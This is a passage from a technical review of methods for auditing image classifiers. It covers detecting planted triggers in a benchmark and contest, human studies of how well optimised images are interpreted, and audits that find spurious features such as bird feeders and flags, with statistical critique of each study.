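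The ranking of the better methods is uncertain because there were only 12 triggers. Optimising a generator's latents beat optimising the class logit with a pattern network by 10 percentage points, but if the triggers were a random sample of possible triggers, the standard error of that difference would also be about 10 points. Similar methods could also give very different results for a single trigger. For the fork trigger, 98% of people chose correctly after seeing images made by optimising the generator's latents, and 1% did after seeing images from the tuned generator.

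For each of the eight patch and natural-object triggers, at least one method led 69% or more of the participants to the right answer. The best method for each trigger, picked after the results were known, gives an average of 89%, while the group that saw all the images averaged 70%. For the strawberry, 35% of that group answered correctly, compared with 69% of the people who saw only the tuned generator's images. Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods, which is sensible when nobody knows which one will work, but the misleading images seem to make people less accurate.

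They also conclude that constructed images achieve more than saliency tools with less input, because they don't require pictures of the trigger. Not needing those pictures is a real advantage, but the two experiments don't compare how well the tools work, since one measured correlations with a mask and the other measured people's answers.

The strength of a trigger does not explain how often people found it. The styles succeeded in 82 to 100% of cases, but no method helped people recognise them reliably. The natural objects had the lowest success rates, but the best methods did better on them than on the patches. This may be partly because the survey offered words as options for natural objects and pictures for the other two kinds. Size may also matter, because a fork in a photograph can be small and half hidden, while an optimised one can fill the patch. The network may therefore respond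 much more strongly to forks than the 31% success rate suggests.

### Choosing from a list and naming a concept

An auditor who sees a brown ring in several images may easily pick "doughnut" from a list of eight, but without the list might think of a tyre, a bracelet or nothing at all. An auditor given the list also knows that there is something to find.

People who didn't recognise the trigger did not guess at random. In 26 of the 108 combinations of method and trigger, at most 5% of people gave the right answer, and random guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. In these cases most people must have seen a resemblance to a wrong option. We therefore can't correct the scores for lucky guesses by assuming random guessing, which would imply that a score of 47% meant about 39% of people had recognised the trigger.

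The same effect can also favour the right option. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but 45% of people chose correctly for the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the alternatives.

They also had CLIP answer the questions, to see whether a program could replace the survey. People did best on images from the generator's latents, but CLIP's average confidence in the right answer for those images was 6%. This test therefore can't be automated with CLIP alone, and an auditor who relied on CLIP to label the images would have missed most of what people saw.

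Casper and colleagues also made the search easier by giving it the planted class. For triggers that work only in one kind of photograph, the methods that paste a feature into a photograph used photographs of that kind. An auditor without this information would have 1,000 classes to inspect, or 999,000 ordered pairs of classes if the concept matters only in photographs of one other class.

The survey also did not include a network without triggers, so it does not provide a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because false alarms can outnumber correct findings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 classes have a serious spurious concept, and an auditor finds half of them. If the auditor also suspects a harmless concept in 30% of the other 900 classes, 50 findings will be correct and 270 will be false, so only about 16% of the suspicions will be right.

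### The SaTML 2024 competition

Contestants in a competition held from September 2023 to March 2024 had two tasks, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The first was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers, using ten images or captions for each. The second was to name four secret triggers in the same network without a list of options. All four were natural objects, and contestants had one guess for each.

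Tagade and Rumbelow entered their prototypes with a diversity term. The other three featured entries worked as follows.

Jieun Yun's team modified the tuned generator. Their objective penalises patches that resemble the planted class, because a picture of a drum can get the answer "drum" without revealing the trigger. They also compared the network with one that had no triggers. If only the network with triggers confuses "drum" with another class, the trigger may look like that class. They used such confusions to select the best patches.

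In *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), Hayden Moore's team at Carnegie Mellon University optimised a patch with a similar penalty, used a CLIP model to describe it in words, and then used a diffusion model to redraw it from the patch and the description. The caption for the doughnut trigger was "there are three donuts in a bag on a table". The bag and the table were not part of the planted trigger, so this approach risks adding unrelated objects.

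Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, constructs no images. It trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's encodings into activations $a$ of the network under study. The encoding of a word such as "carrot" then becomes a direction $v$ among those activations, and

$$\nabla_a f_c(a) \cdot v$$

measures how much the logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. A language model supplied a list of words related to ImageNet's classes. Nicolson ranked them by how much more sensitive the network was to each word than a clean network was.

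Yun's team came first in the survey and set a new record, followed by Moore's team, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow. In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organisers wrote that they expected images with strong priors to do well because people could recognise these triggers. The order fits this expectation, since prototypes have the weakest prior of the image-based entries. Casper and colleagues point out in their report on the contest that a weak prior may still help with uncommon features, which the survey did not measure.

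The list below gives the guesses for the secret triggers, with each trigger's success rate in brackets. Hieu Minh Nguyen used SNAFUE and took part only in this task.

| Planted class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trigger | spoon (24.2%) | carrot (32.2%) | chair (17.6%) | potted plant (40.0%) |
| Yun's team | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
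| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore's team | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. This is stronger evidence than the survey, because contestants had to name triggers such as "carrot" without a list to pick from. But the contestants were specialists, and they knew that each class had exactly one trigger and that it was an everyday object.

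Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. An auditor looking for ordinary spurious correlations seldom has a clean network, because a second network trained on ImageNet would probably have the same correlations. The comparison was helpful but not essential, since Tagade and Rumbelow found three triggers without it, as did Moore's team.

Some of the guesses marked wrong may still be true of the network. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the network may well have learned to rely on them from ordinary photographs. The contest could only count the planted answer as correct, but an auditor who reported the gloves might have found the kind of spurious correlation that audits are meant to catch.

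### Later uses

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) applied the text method to ImageNet and a collection of chest X-rays. The method suits medical images because an auditor can test a new concept by typing its name, without collecting and labelling examples. They describe their results as early, but report that the method gave reasonable explanations that could help debug networks.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used eight planted triggers, four patches and four natural objects, to test a defence instead of an audit. The defence trains a network to withstand changes to its internal activations. It improved the trade-off between accuracy and trigger removal 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for patches, but only 1.5% more for natural objects. Results on planted patches may therefore be a poor guide to how well a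 method handles objects that belong in a scene.

### Planted and ordinary associations

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn planted triggers strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding real bugs. Their tests of SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 give some idea of the difference. For pairs of classes that the network often confused, 6.9% of the natural patches that SNAFUE selected changed the prediction to the intended class in at least half of the photographs. For patches cut from photographs of the intended class, the figure was 10.4%. The planted patches worked in 92 to 98% of photographs, so they influence the network more than a piece of the real object usually does.

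The planted associations are even more unusual because they link classes that have little in common. When SNAFUE searched for natural patches that would make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 worked at least half the time. SNAFUE may have missed more effective patches, so these figures do not set an upper limit on how strong ordinary associations can be.

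An ordinary spurious correlation is also less clearly defined than a planted trigger, which has one agreed name. The "dumbbell" logit might rise a little for a forearm, a gym bench or a mirror, with none of them sufficient alone. An image optimised for the class could mix all three, and a patch search might find no single patch that works. An auditor would also have to decide whether to call the concept the arm, the hand or bare skin.

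In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualisation methods give different results for normal networks and networks deliberately trained to behave abnormally. The methods detected highly abnormal networks but did poorly on subtler cases, and they often failed to identify the inputs that cause the abnormal behaviour, such as images with a spurious cue. This supports the concern that success with strong triggers may not carry over to weak ones.

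The network could also represent planted triggers differently from ordinary concepts. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) cites research that found unusual features in the hidden layers of networks with planted triggers, but concludes that these networks are still suitable for testing explanations of the output. If so, results for class logits are safer to generalise to ordinary concepts than results for inner units.

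Failure on these triggers is not conclusive either, though a method that can't reveal a smiley that works 96% of the time seems unlikely to reveal a forearm that adds a little to a score. TABOR was designed for much smaller triggers, and Casper and colleagues doubt that a poor result on 12 triggers is strong evidence against a tool. In their report on the competition, they call the benchmark a "basic sanity check".

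## From a synthetic image to a tested claim

An ordinary classifier has no planted trigger to check an auditor's answer against. An auditor might see an arm in the optimised image for "dumbbell" and conclude that arms influence how the classifier labels photographs. That conclusion relies on five premises, any of which could be false.

| Premise | Check | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
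| The image contains an arm | People who don't know the class describe the image | Hardly anyone mentions an arm |
| "Arm" is the right name for what the classifier responds to | Someone who knows only the name predicts which photographs score higher | The predictions are no better than guessing |
| The classifier put the arm there, not the prior | Repeat the search without the classifier | Arms appear just as often |
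| Arms affect photographs too | Add arms to photographs or remove them | The logit doesn't change |
| The effect is large enough to matter | Estimate how many predictions change, with a margin of error | Even the upper limit is too small to matter |

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%.

The test on photographs matters most. If removing arms from photographs lowers the "dumbbell" logit, the classifier relies on arms, even if the arm in the optimised image came from the prior. The checks on the image itself still help the auditor choose which hypotheses to test. They also help to interpret a negative result. If removing arms has no effect, what looked like a forearm may have been the leg of a gym bench, and the auditor should test that possibility too before clearing the classifier.

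People easily see familiar shapes in noise, as the survey participants who recognised jellybeans in TABOR's images may have done. Someone who knows that an image should show a dumbbell may be especially likely to see an arm holding it. So the people who describe the image should not know its class, and they should also describe images for unrelated classes. If they report arms just as often in the image for "teapot", their reports are weak evidence that the classifier relies on arms to recognise dumbbells.

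To assess the prior's influence, the auditor can use the comparisons with unguided pictures described earlier. A low path similarity is a warning that the classifier may treat photographs differently from synthetic images, but the auditor would have to test photographs to find out.

How large an effect must be to matter depends on how the classifier is used. Suppose its accuracy is 20 points lower on bare dumbbells than on held ones, and 5% of the dumbbells it will see are bare. Its reliance on the arm then lowers accuracy on the class by about one point. The auditor should choose the smallest effect that would matter before running the test, because otherwise almost any difference could count as confirmation. A test can also show that an effect is negligible. If removing the arm changes the prediction in none of 200 photographs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change the prediction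 in fewer than about 1.5% of photographs from the same source.

### How well people interpret optimised images

Someone who has correctly identified what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with inner units of InceptionV1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least. The images were either photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and chose the one they thought would excite it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

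| What participants saw | Accuracy with optimised images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low images (10 people) | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Nine high and nine low images (23 other people) | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| One high image (the same 23 people) | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The margins are two standard errors. Without any images to learn from, the first group did little better than guessing, so optimised images help. But photographs helped more. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who hadn't. An auditor who looks at a single optimised image is in the same position as the people who scored 64%.

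The optimised images excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When the researchers stopped the search once the images excited the units as strongly as the photographs did, the images showed almost nothing meaningful. Going beyond that level therefore seems necessary to make the concept visible, although it may make the image less like anything in a photograph.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict responses to natural inputs, which is also what an auditor wants to do. But photographs can't help an auditor find a concept that none of them contains, such as the hospital tag.

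Participants may have reached some of the correct answers by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a similar task but replaced the high-scoring photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the low-scoring ones. The scores of 72% and 82% may therefore overstate how well people understood the optimised images. This doesn't affect the 64% score, because those participants saw no low-scoring images.

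The test photographs were also the easiest possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses to this task for 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for every network they compared. They then made the task slightly harder for two networks by choosing test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. This is a problem for audits because most photographs that a classifier has to label activate its units even less strongly.

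An auditor usually wants to know what would happen if a concept were missing. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, came closer to this question. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in another. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

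The researchers compared five groups of 50 people. People who saw no other images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw nine optimised images were right 67% of the time. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs with everything except the most important patch blurred, and they were right 66 to 67% of the time. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time, so people who saw optimised images did only about four points better than this simple rule. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only one to six points better than the participants.

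The square may have been too large or too small for some concepts, which would make every kind of image look less useful than it is. In a similar task, Fel and colleagues found that their MACO images helped people more than the older kind, so the result also depends on how the images are made.

An auditor has to put the concept into words, which none of these tasks requires. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe what features of six vision transformers responded to, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps. The researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the photographs and one another. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with an average rating of 3.68. But their descriptions of these features agreed with one another least and matched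 the photographs second worst, so confidence in a description is poor evidence that it is correct.

### The academic gown study

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow started with optimised images and then ran a test on photographs. They used ResNet-18 to make prototypes for two ImageNet classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square cap that graduates wear. The gown prototype prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, while the mortarboard prototype showed a much fainter face.

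From these two images they derived two hypotheses:

1. ResNet-18 recognises academic gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people.
2. ResNet-18 is likely to mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown if the photograph also shows a face.

For the gown test, the researchers collected 100 random photographs from the internet, 50 of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people in gowns, and tried to keep image quality, setting and size similar. For the mortarboard test, they used photographs of mortarboards with and without a face, and made sure those with a face showed no gowns.

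| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | not reported |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | not reported |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences were in the predicted direction. Tagade and Rumbelow also inspected ImageNet's training images and report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented, but give no counts.

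The gown prototype is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on skin tone than that it relies on faces. If a face raises the "academic gown" logit, the search has to draw the face in some colour, even if the colour doesn't affect the logit. Darkening the face in the prototype and measuring the logit again would have been a quick check. Repeating the search from other starting noise would have shown whether the face was usually light.

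People might also have made the same predictions without seeing a prototype. Many already know that some classifiers do worse on darker-skinned people and that graduates in mortarboards usually wear gowns. An audit could test this by asking some people to predict the classifier's mistakes from the class names alone, just as the studies of inner units included people who saw no optimised images. If their predictions were as good as those of people who saw the prototypes, the prototypes would have contributed little.

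### How strong the two results are

The reported percentages don't quite fit the group sizes. With 50 photographs, 72.5% would be 36.25 correct answers. Groups of 40, with 29 and 24 correct answers, would give both gown percentages, but the paper doesn't mention leaving out any photographs. It gives no group sizes for the mortarboards, and 92.3% and 70.5% of 50 aren't whole numbers either.

Taking the stated 50 per group, the 95% interval for the difference in gown accuracy, in percentage points, is

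$$12.5 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 12.5 \pm 18.4$$

or about −6 to +31. The data are compatible with no difference between the groups, and also with a very large one. With 40 per group, the interval would be −8 to +33.

This is a weak test of the hypothesis rather than evidence against it. If the true difference were 12.5 points, a study with 50 photographs per group would detect it only about 27% of the time. The number per group needed to detect it 80% of the time is

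$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 220$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies.

The evidence for the mortarboard result is stronger. If each group had 50 photographs, the 95% interval for the 21.8-point difference would be about +7 to +36 points. The reported percentages would also fit 36 correct answers out of 39 and 31 out of 44, which would give an interval of +6 to +38. About 46 photographs per group are enough to detect a difference this large 80% of the time.

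But the accuracy figures count every wrong answer, whereas the hypothesis was specifically that the classifier would mistake these mortarboards for gowns. With a face in the picture, the average probability of "academic gown" was 0.20 higher and that of "mortarboard" was 0.10 lower, so half of the increase came from "mortarboard" and half from the remaining classes. These changes support the hypothesis, but the paper doesn't report how many of the mortarboards the classifier labelled as gowns.

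### Photographs from the web and edited photographs

Even with 220 photographs per group, the gown test would show only an association, because two sets of photographs from the web can differ in many ways besides skin tone. Some people in gowns also wear a mortarboard, and the classifier may label those photographs "mortarboard", which counts as a mistake. Suppose it correctly labels 85% of the gowns without a mortarboard and 50% of those with one, whatever the person's skin tone. If 40% of the lighter-skinned people and 70% of the darker-skinned people wear one, its accuracy will be 71% for the lighter-skinned group and 60.5% for the darker-skinned group. This 10.5-point gap is nearly the reported difference, even though skin tone has no effect on the classifier in this example.

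Lighting is another possible explanation. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that faces were on average darker in images of African-Americans than in images of Caucasians, and that errors in matching faces varied with brightness. Lighting also makes it hard to sort people by skin tone. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) states that ratings from web photographs are likely to contain more errors than those from photographs taken under controlled conditions.

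The mortarboard photographs probably differed in other ways too. A mortarboard without a face may fill the picture against a plain background, while one on somebody's head is smaller and appears alongside clothes and a background scene.

A paired edit avoids these problems by changing one thing in a photograph and keeping everything else the same, including details that would differ between photographs of different people or places. For example, the auditor could darken or lighten the face above a gown, or replace the face under a mortarboard with the back of a head.

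Editing a single feature in photographs can change the conclusion about what a classifier relies on, as research on programs that classify faces as male or female shows. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes an evaluation of three commercial programs that found accuracy gaps of 23.8 to 36.0 points for darker-skinned women. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) edited the skin tone in photographs from that evaluation. Depending on the editing method, lightening the skin corrected the answer for 5 or 9 of 212 darker-skinned women, and darkening it led to a wrong answer for 0 or 2 of 296 lighter-skinned women. The study concludes that skin tone alone has little effect. But according to the 2020 paper, the 2018 study tested an open-source classifier, so its results don't directly explain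 the gaps in the commercial programs.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) reached a similar conclusion using synthetic faces matched on other attributes. Skin colour had a significant effect in collected photographs but not in the matched faces, where age, hair length and facial hair mattered. However, racial differences can remain in controlled comparisons. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also used synthetic faces and found that three identity verification programs were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for Caucasian ones.

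Paired edits show what the classifier relies on, but comparing groups, with enough photographs, is still necessary to show who is affected. If the gown classifier fails more often on darker-skinned people because of their hairstyles, editing their skin tone will have no effect, but these people will still get worse results.

Pairs also require fewer photographs. Suppose an auditor darkens the faces in 50 photographs, and the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong in six and from wrong to right in none. Accuracy drops by 12 points, almost the same as the difference in the gown study, but the 95% interval is about 3 to 21 points. If 14.5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% change the other way, about 80 photographs are enough to detect the 12.5-point drop 80% of the time. Comparing separate groups would require 440 in total.

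The edit itself can lower the score, for instance by leaving an unnatural edge. To detect this, the auditor can edit in both directions. If darkening and lightening both lower accuracy, the editing is probably the cause. As another control, the auditor can recolour part of the background by the same amount. People should also check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used synthetic faces for which nine people had checked each attribute, to confirm that the edits worked and the person still looked the same.

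### Counterfactual alignment

An auditor who edits skin tone has to choose the concept first. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, instead change a picture until the classifier's output falls, then use other classifiers to find which concepts changed along with the output.

The method needs an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained to compress a picture into a code and rebuild it. Let $z_0$ be the code for a picture, $D$ the decoder that rebuilds it, and $f_b$ the classifier under study, with an output between 0 and 1. The method moves the code in the direction that lowers this output:

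$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

It increases $\lambda$ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The picture rebuilt from $z_\lambda$, written $x_\lambda$, is the counterfactual image, and $x_0$ is the picture rebuilt from the unchanged code. A second classifier $f_1$, trained to detect a concept such as a face, then scores the pictures before and after the change. The relative change is

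$$\frac{f_1(x_\lambda) - f_1(x_0)}{f_b(x_\lambda) - f_b(x_0)}$$

Both terms use the rebuilt picture $x_0$ instead of the original photograph, so the result doesn't include the effect of compressing and rebuilding it. If the "academic gown" output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the face detector's output falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the relative change is 1. If the face detector's output stays at 0.8, the relative change is 0. A negative value means one output rises as the other falls.

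Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 classifiers for attributes of celebrities' faces. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the predictions, but the relative change between them was low, so the classifier did not seem to rely on the association in the data. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, but the relative change between them was high.

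The method was tested on a classifier deliberately biased by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". With this bias, the relative change for "arched eyebrows" in an example picture rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This shows the method can detect a built-in bias, but a value near 1 doesn't mean that the classifier relies mainly on the concept. The eyebrow term accounted for only $0.3 \times 0.97$, or about 29%, of the drop in the biased output.

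The method was also applied to classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The relative change with a detector for water backgrounds was 0.35 for an ordinary classifier and 0.25 for one trained with GroupDRO, a method that tries to reduce errors in the worst-performing group. The GroupDRO classifier also separated the two types of bird much better, which is expected if it relied less on the background.

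The second classifier can mislead the auditor. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier whose outputs both fall when the image shows a beach. Changing a farm into a beach would lower both outputs, although the animals stay the same. The face classifiers in their paper also share every layer except the last, so a change that exploits a flaw in the shared layers could affect many outputs at once. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, trained on different data.

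The autoencoder also limits the method, which can't reveal reliance on a concept that the decoder can't change. Cohen and colleagues found that their autoencoder had difficulty altering birds, probably because it had learned from a very broad collection of images. If the method suggested that the gown classifier relied on faces, the auditor could test this without the autoencoder or a second classifier by editing the faces in ordinary photographs and counting the changed predictions.

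## What audits have found in trained classifiers

The academic gown study examined two classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used optimised images to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested many of the suspected features on photographs. They looked for concepts that are enough on their own to make a classifier predict a class, which they call harmful spurious features. A bird feeder, for example, can make a classifier predict a hummingbird when there is no bird in the picture.

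### Bird feeders, graffiti and leaves

The search used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because an ordinary network would have produced noise. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations in the next-to-last layer, plus a constant, so each photograph comes with a list of 2,048 contributions. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the lists for all the training photographs of a class and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of contributions that vary most between photographs. The logit then becomes

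$$f_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and one component turned out to respond to it. In an earlier audit, Singla and Feizi had inspected the five most important single units for each class of another robust ResNet-50. For "hummingbird" these units all responded to similar photographs, and the feeder went unnoticed.

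To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image $g$ and searched for a limited change $\delta$ that raises the component's contribution:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 30}\; \alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

A search that starts from a grey image has to create the concept, whereas one that starts from a photograph may only exaggerate what is already there. The researchers made grey-start images for the 128 components that varied most in each class, and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.

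A researcher then looked at each of the ten images, together with heatmaps and the five training photographs to which the component contributed most. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the object, the photographs consistently contained the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

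Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the components and the training photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature. The optimised image mainly helps to judge whether the feature is harmful. If the network confidently predicts "hummingbird" for an image that shows only a feeder, the feeder is probably sufficient for that prediction.

To confirm this, they sorted the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by $\alpha_l$. For each of their main examples, they examined 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car", where the concept was graffiti). All four classifiers labelled photographs of leaves without an animal "koala". Many of the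 77 hummingbird photographs showed red flowers, which also appear in the optimised image, so the researchers searched Flickr for more pictures of feeders. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

### How strongly classifiers respond

For a larger test, Neuhaus and colleagues built a collection called Spurious ImageNet. They selected 100 of the features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the concept but not the object. "Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes, but the list of classes doesn't show whether its concept is the arm that Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed in 2015.

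The researchers measured reliance with the area under the curve (AUC). For "hummingbird", this is the chance that a classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random validation photograph of the bird than to a random photograph from the new collection. A classifier that ignores feeders and flowers should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the networks, before and after a repair they call SpuFix.

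| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
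| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

More accurate networks tend to rely less on these concepts, but there are clear exceptions. The ordinary ResNet-50 is less accurate than ResNet-101 but has a much better AUC. Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore mean picking the one that feeders and graffiti mislead more.

These figures don't measure how often a feeder leads to a mistake, because the researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had misclassified it. If a classifier reported a hummingbird in only 2% of photographs of empty feeders, a search through 10,000 such photographs would still find 200 mistakes, more than enough to fill a set of 75. The collection proves that the concept can be sufficient in real photographs. It also allows comparisons between networks, although these are slightly unfair to the four classifiers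 that helped to select the pictures. The robust ResNet-50, which has the worst score in the table, was one of the four and also supplied the ranking.

### Flowers for bees and flags for flagpoles

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, searched for text prompts instead of pixels. Their generator draws an image $G(z,t)$ from random noise $z$ and a prompt $t$. The prompt contains one or more "soft" words, which are lists of numbers that need not match any word in the dictionary, and the search adjusts these to minimise

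$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log P_c(G(z,t))\big]$$

It draws new noise at every step, so the final prompt has to work for many pictures and not just one.

For CaffeNet, the images optimised for "bee" showed flowers and no bees. Those for "flagpole" showed the US flag, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. For a robust ResNet-50, the images for "padlock" showed a pattern of wood. When the researchers restricted the search on the ResNet-50 to real words, the prompt for "bee" became "a picture of flower cluster". An older method with a different generator produced images of bees for CaffeNet. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this generator could produce little except what its training images showed, which concealed the reliance on flowers. But the two methods also differ in what they adjust and in their objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect.

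They also wanted to find spurious features without a person looking at the pictures. For each class, they took the five most important units in the last hidden layer, as Singla and Feizi had done, and optimised a prompt for the class and one unit $i$ together:

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log P_c(G(z,t)) - r_i(G(z,t))\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the unit's activation. They generated ten images from each prompt, and a segmentation program marked the pixels that belonged to the object named by the class. The rule labels the unit "core" if the average share of marked pixels is at least a threshold $\delta$, and "spurious" otherwise.

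The rule has a sensible basis, since classifying an image as "bee" when it contains no bee is evidence that something else is sufficient for that label. But the share of pixels also depends on the object's size. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a ping-pong ball 40 pixels across covers about 0.5% of the area, so with a threshold of 1%, the rule would call the unit spurious even if every picture contained a ball. Conversely, if the generator draws a large bee on every flower, the rule would call the unit core, although the classifier may be responding only to the flower.

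Pennisi and colleagues compared the rule with the labels people gave the units in Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi's audit. They chose 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious units from zero to five. The rule matched these labels more than 80% of the time for animals and other animate classes whose five units all had the same label, and about 50% of the time for classes with mixed labels.

The paper attributes the 50% agreement in the 60 mixed classes to mistakes in the human labels, but the method may instead be failing to distinguish between units of the same class, which would explain the result equally well. In these classes, 150 of the 300 units are spurious, so random guessing would also give 50% agreement. The objective rewards every image for looking like the class, whichever unit it is meant to show, so the five sets of images for a class may look much alike. A rule that identifies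 which classes depend on their surroundings, but not which units are responsible, would do well on the uniform classes and no better than chance on the mixed ones.

In a further study, 100 students rated, from 1 to 5, how closely an explanation image resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. The new images averaged 3.08, and images made by exaggerating a unit's response to a photograph averaged 2.40. These ratings measure how recognisable the images are, but they don't test whether the classifier predicts "bee" for a photograph of flowers.

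The other audit includes that kind of test for "flagpole". Neuhaus and colleagues independently found the link to the US flag and collected photographs with the flag but no flagpole that classifiers labelled "flagpole". They used different networks from CaffeNet, so the flag was unlikely to be a peculiarity of one generator or one classifier.

### Units that respond to text

The previous audits start from a class. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, start from the units in a late layer and look for any that are unlike the rest, on the assumption that a unit for watermarks will stand out among units for fur and wheels. They optimise several images for each unit with the method of Olah and colleagues, show the images to the whole network, and record the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives unit $i$ a list of activations $r_i$. The distance between two units is

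$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

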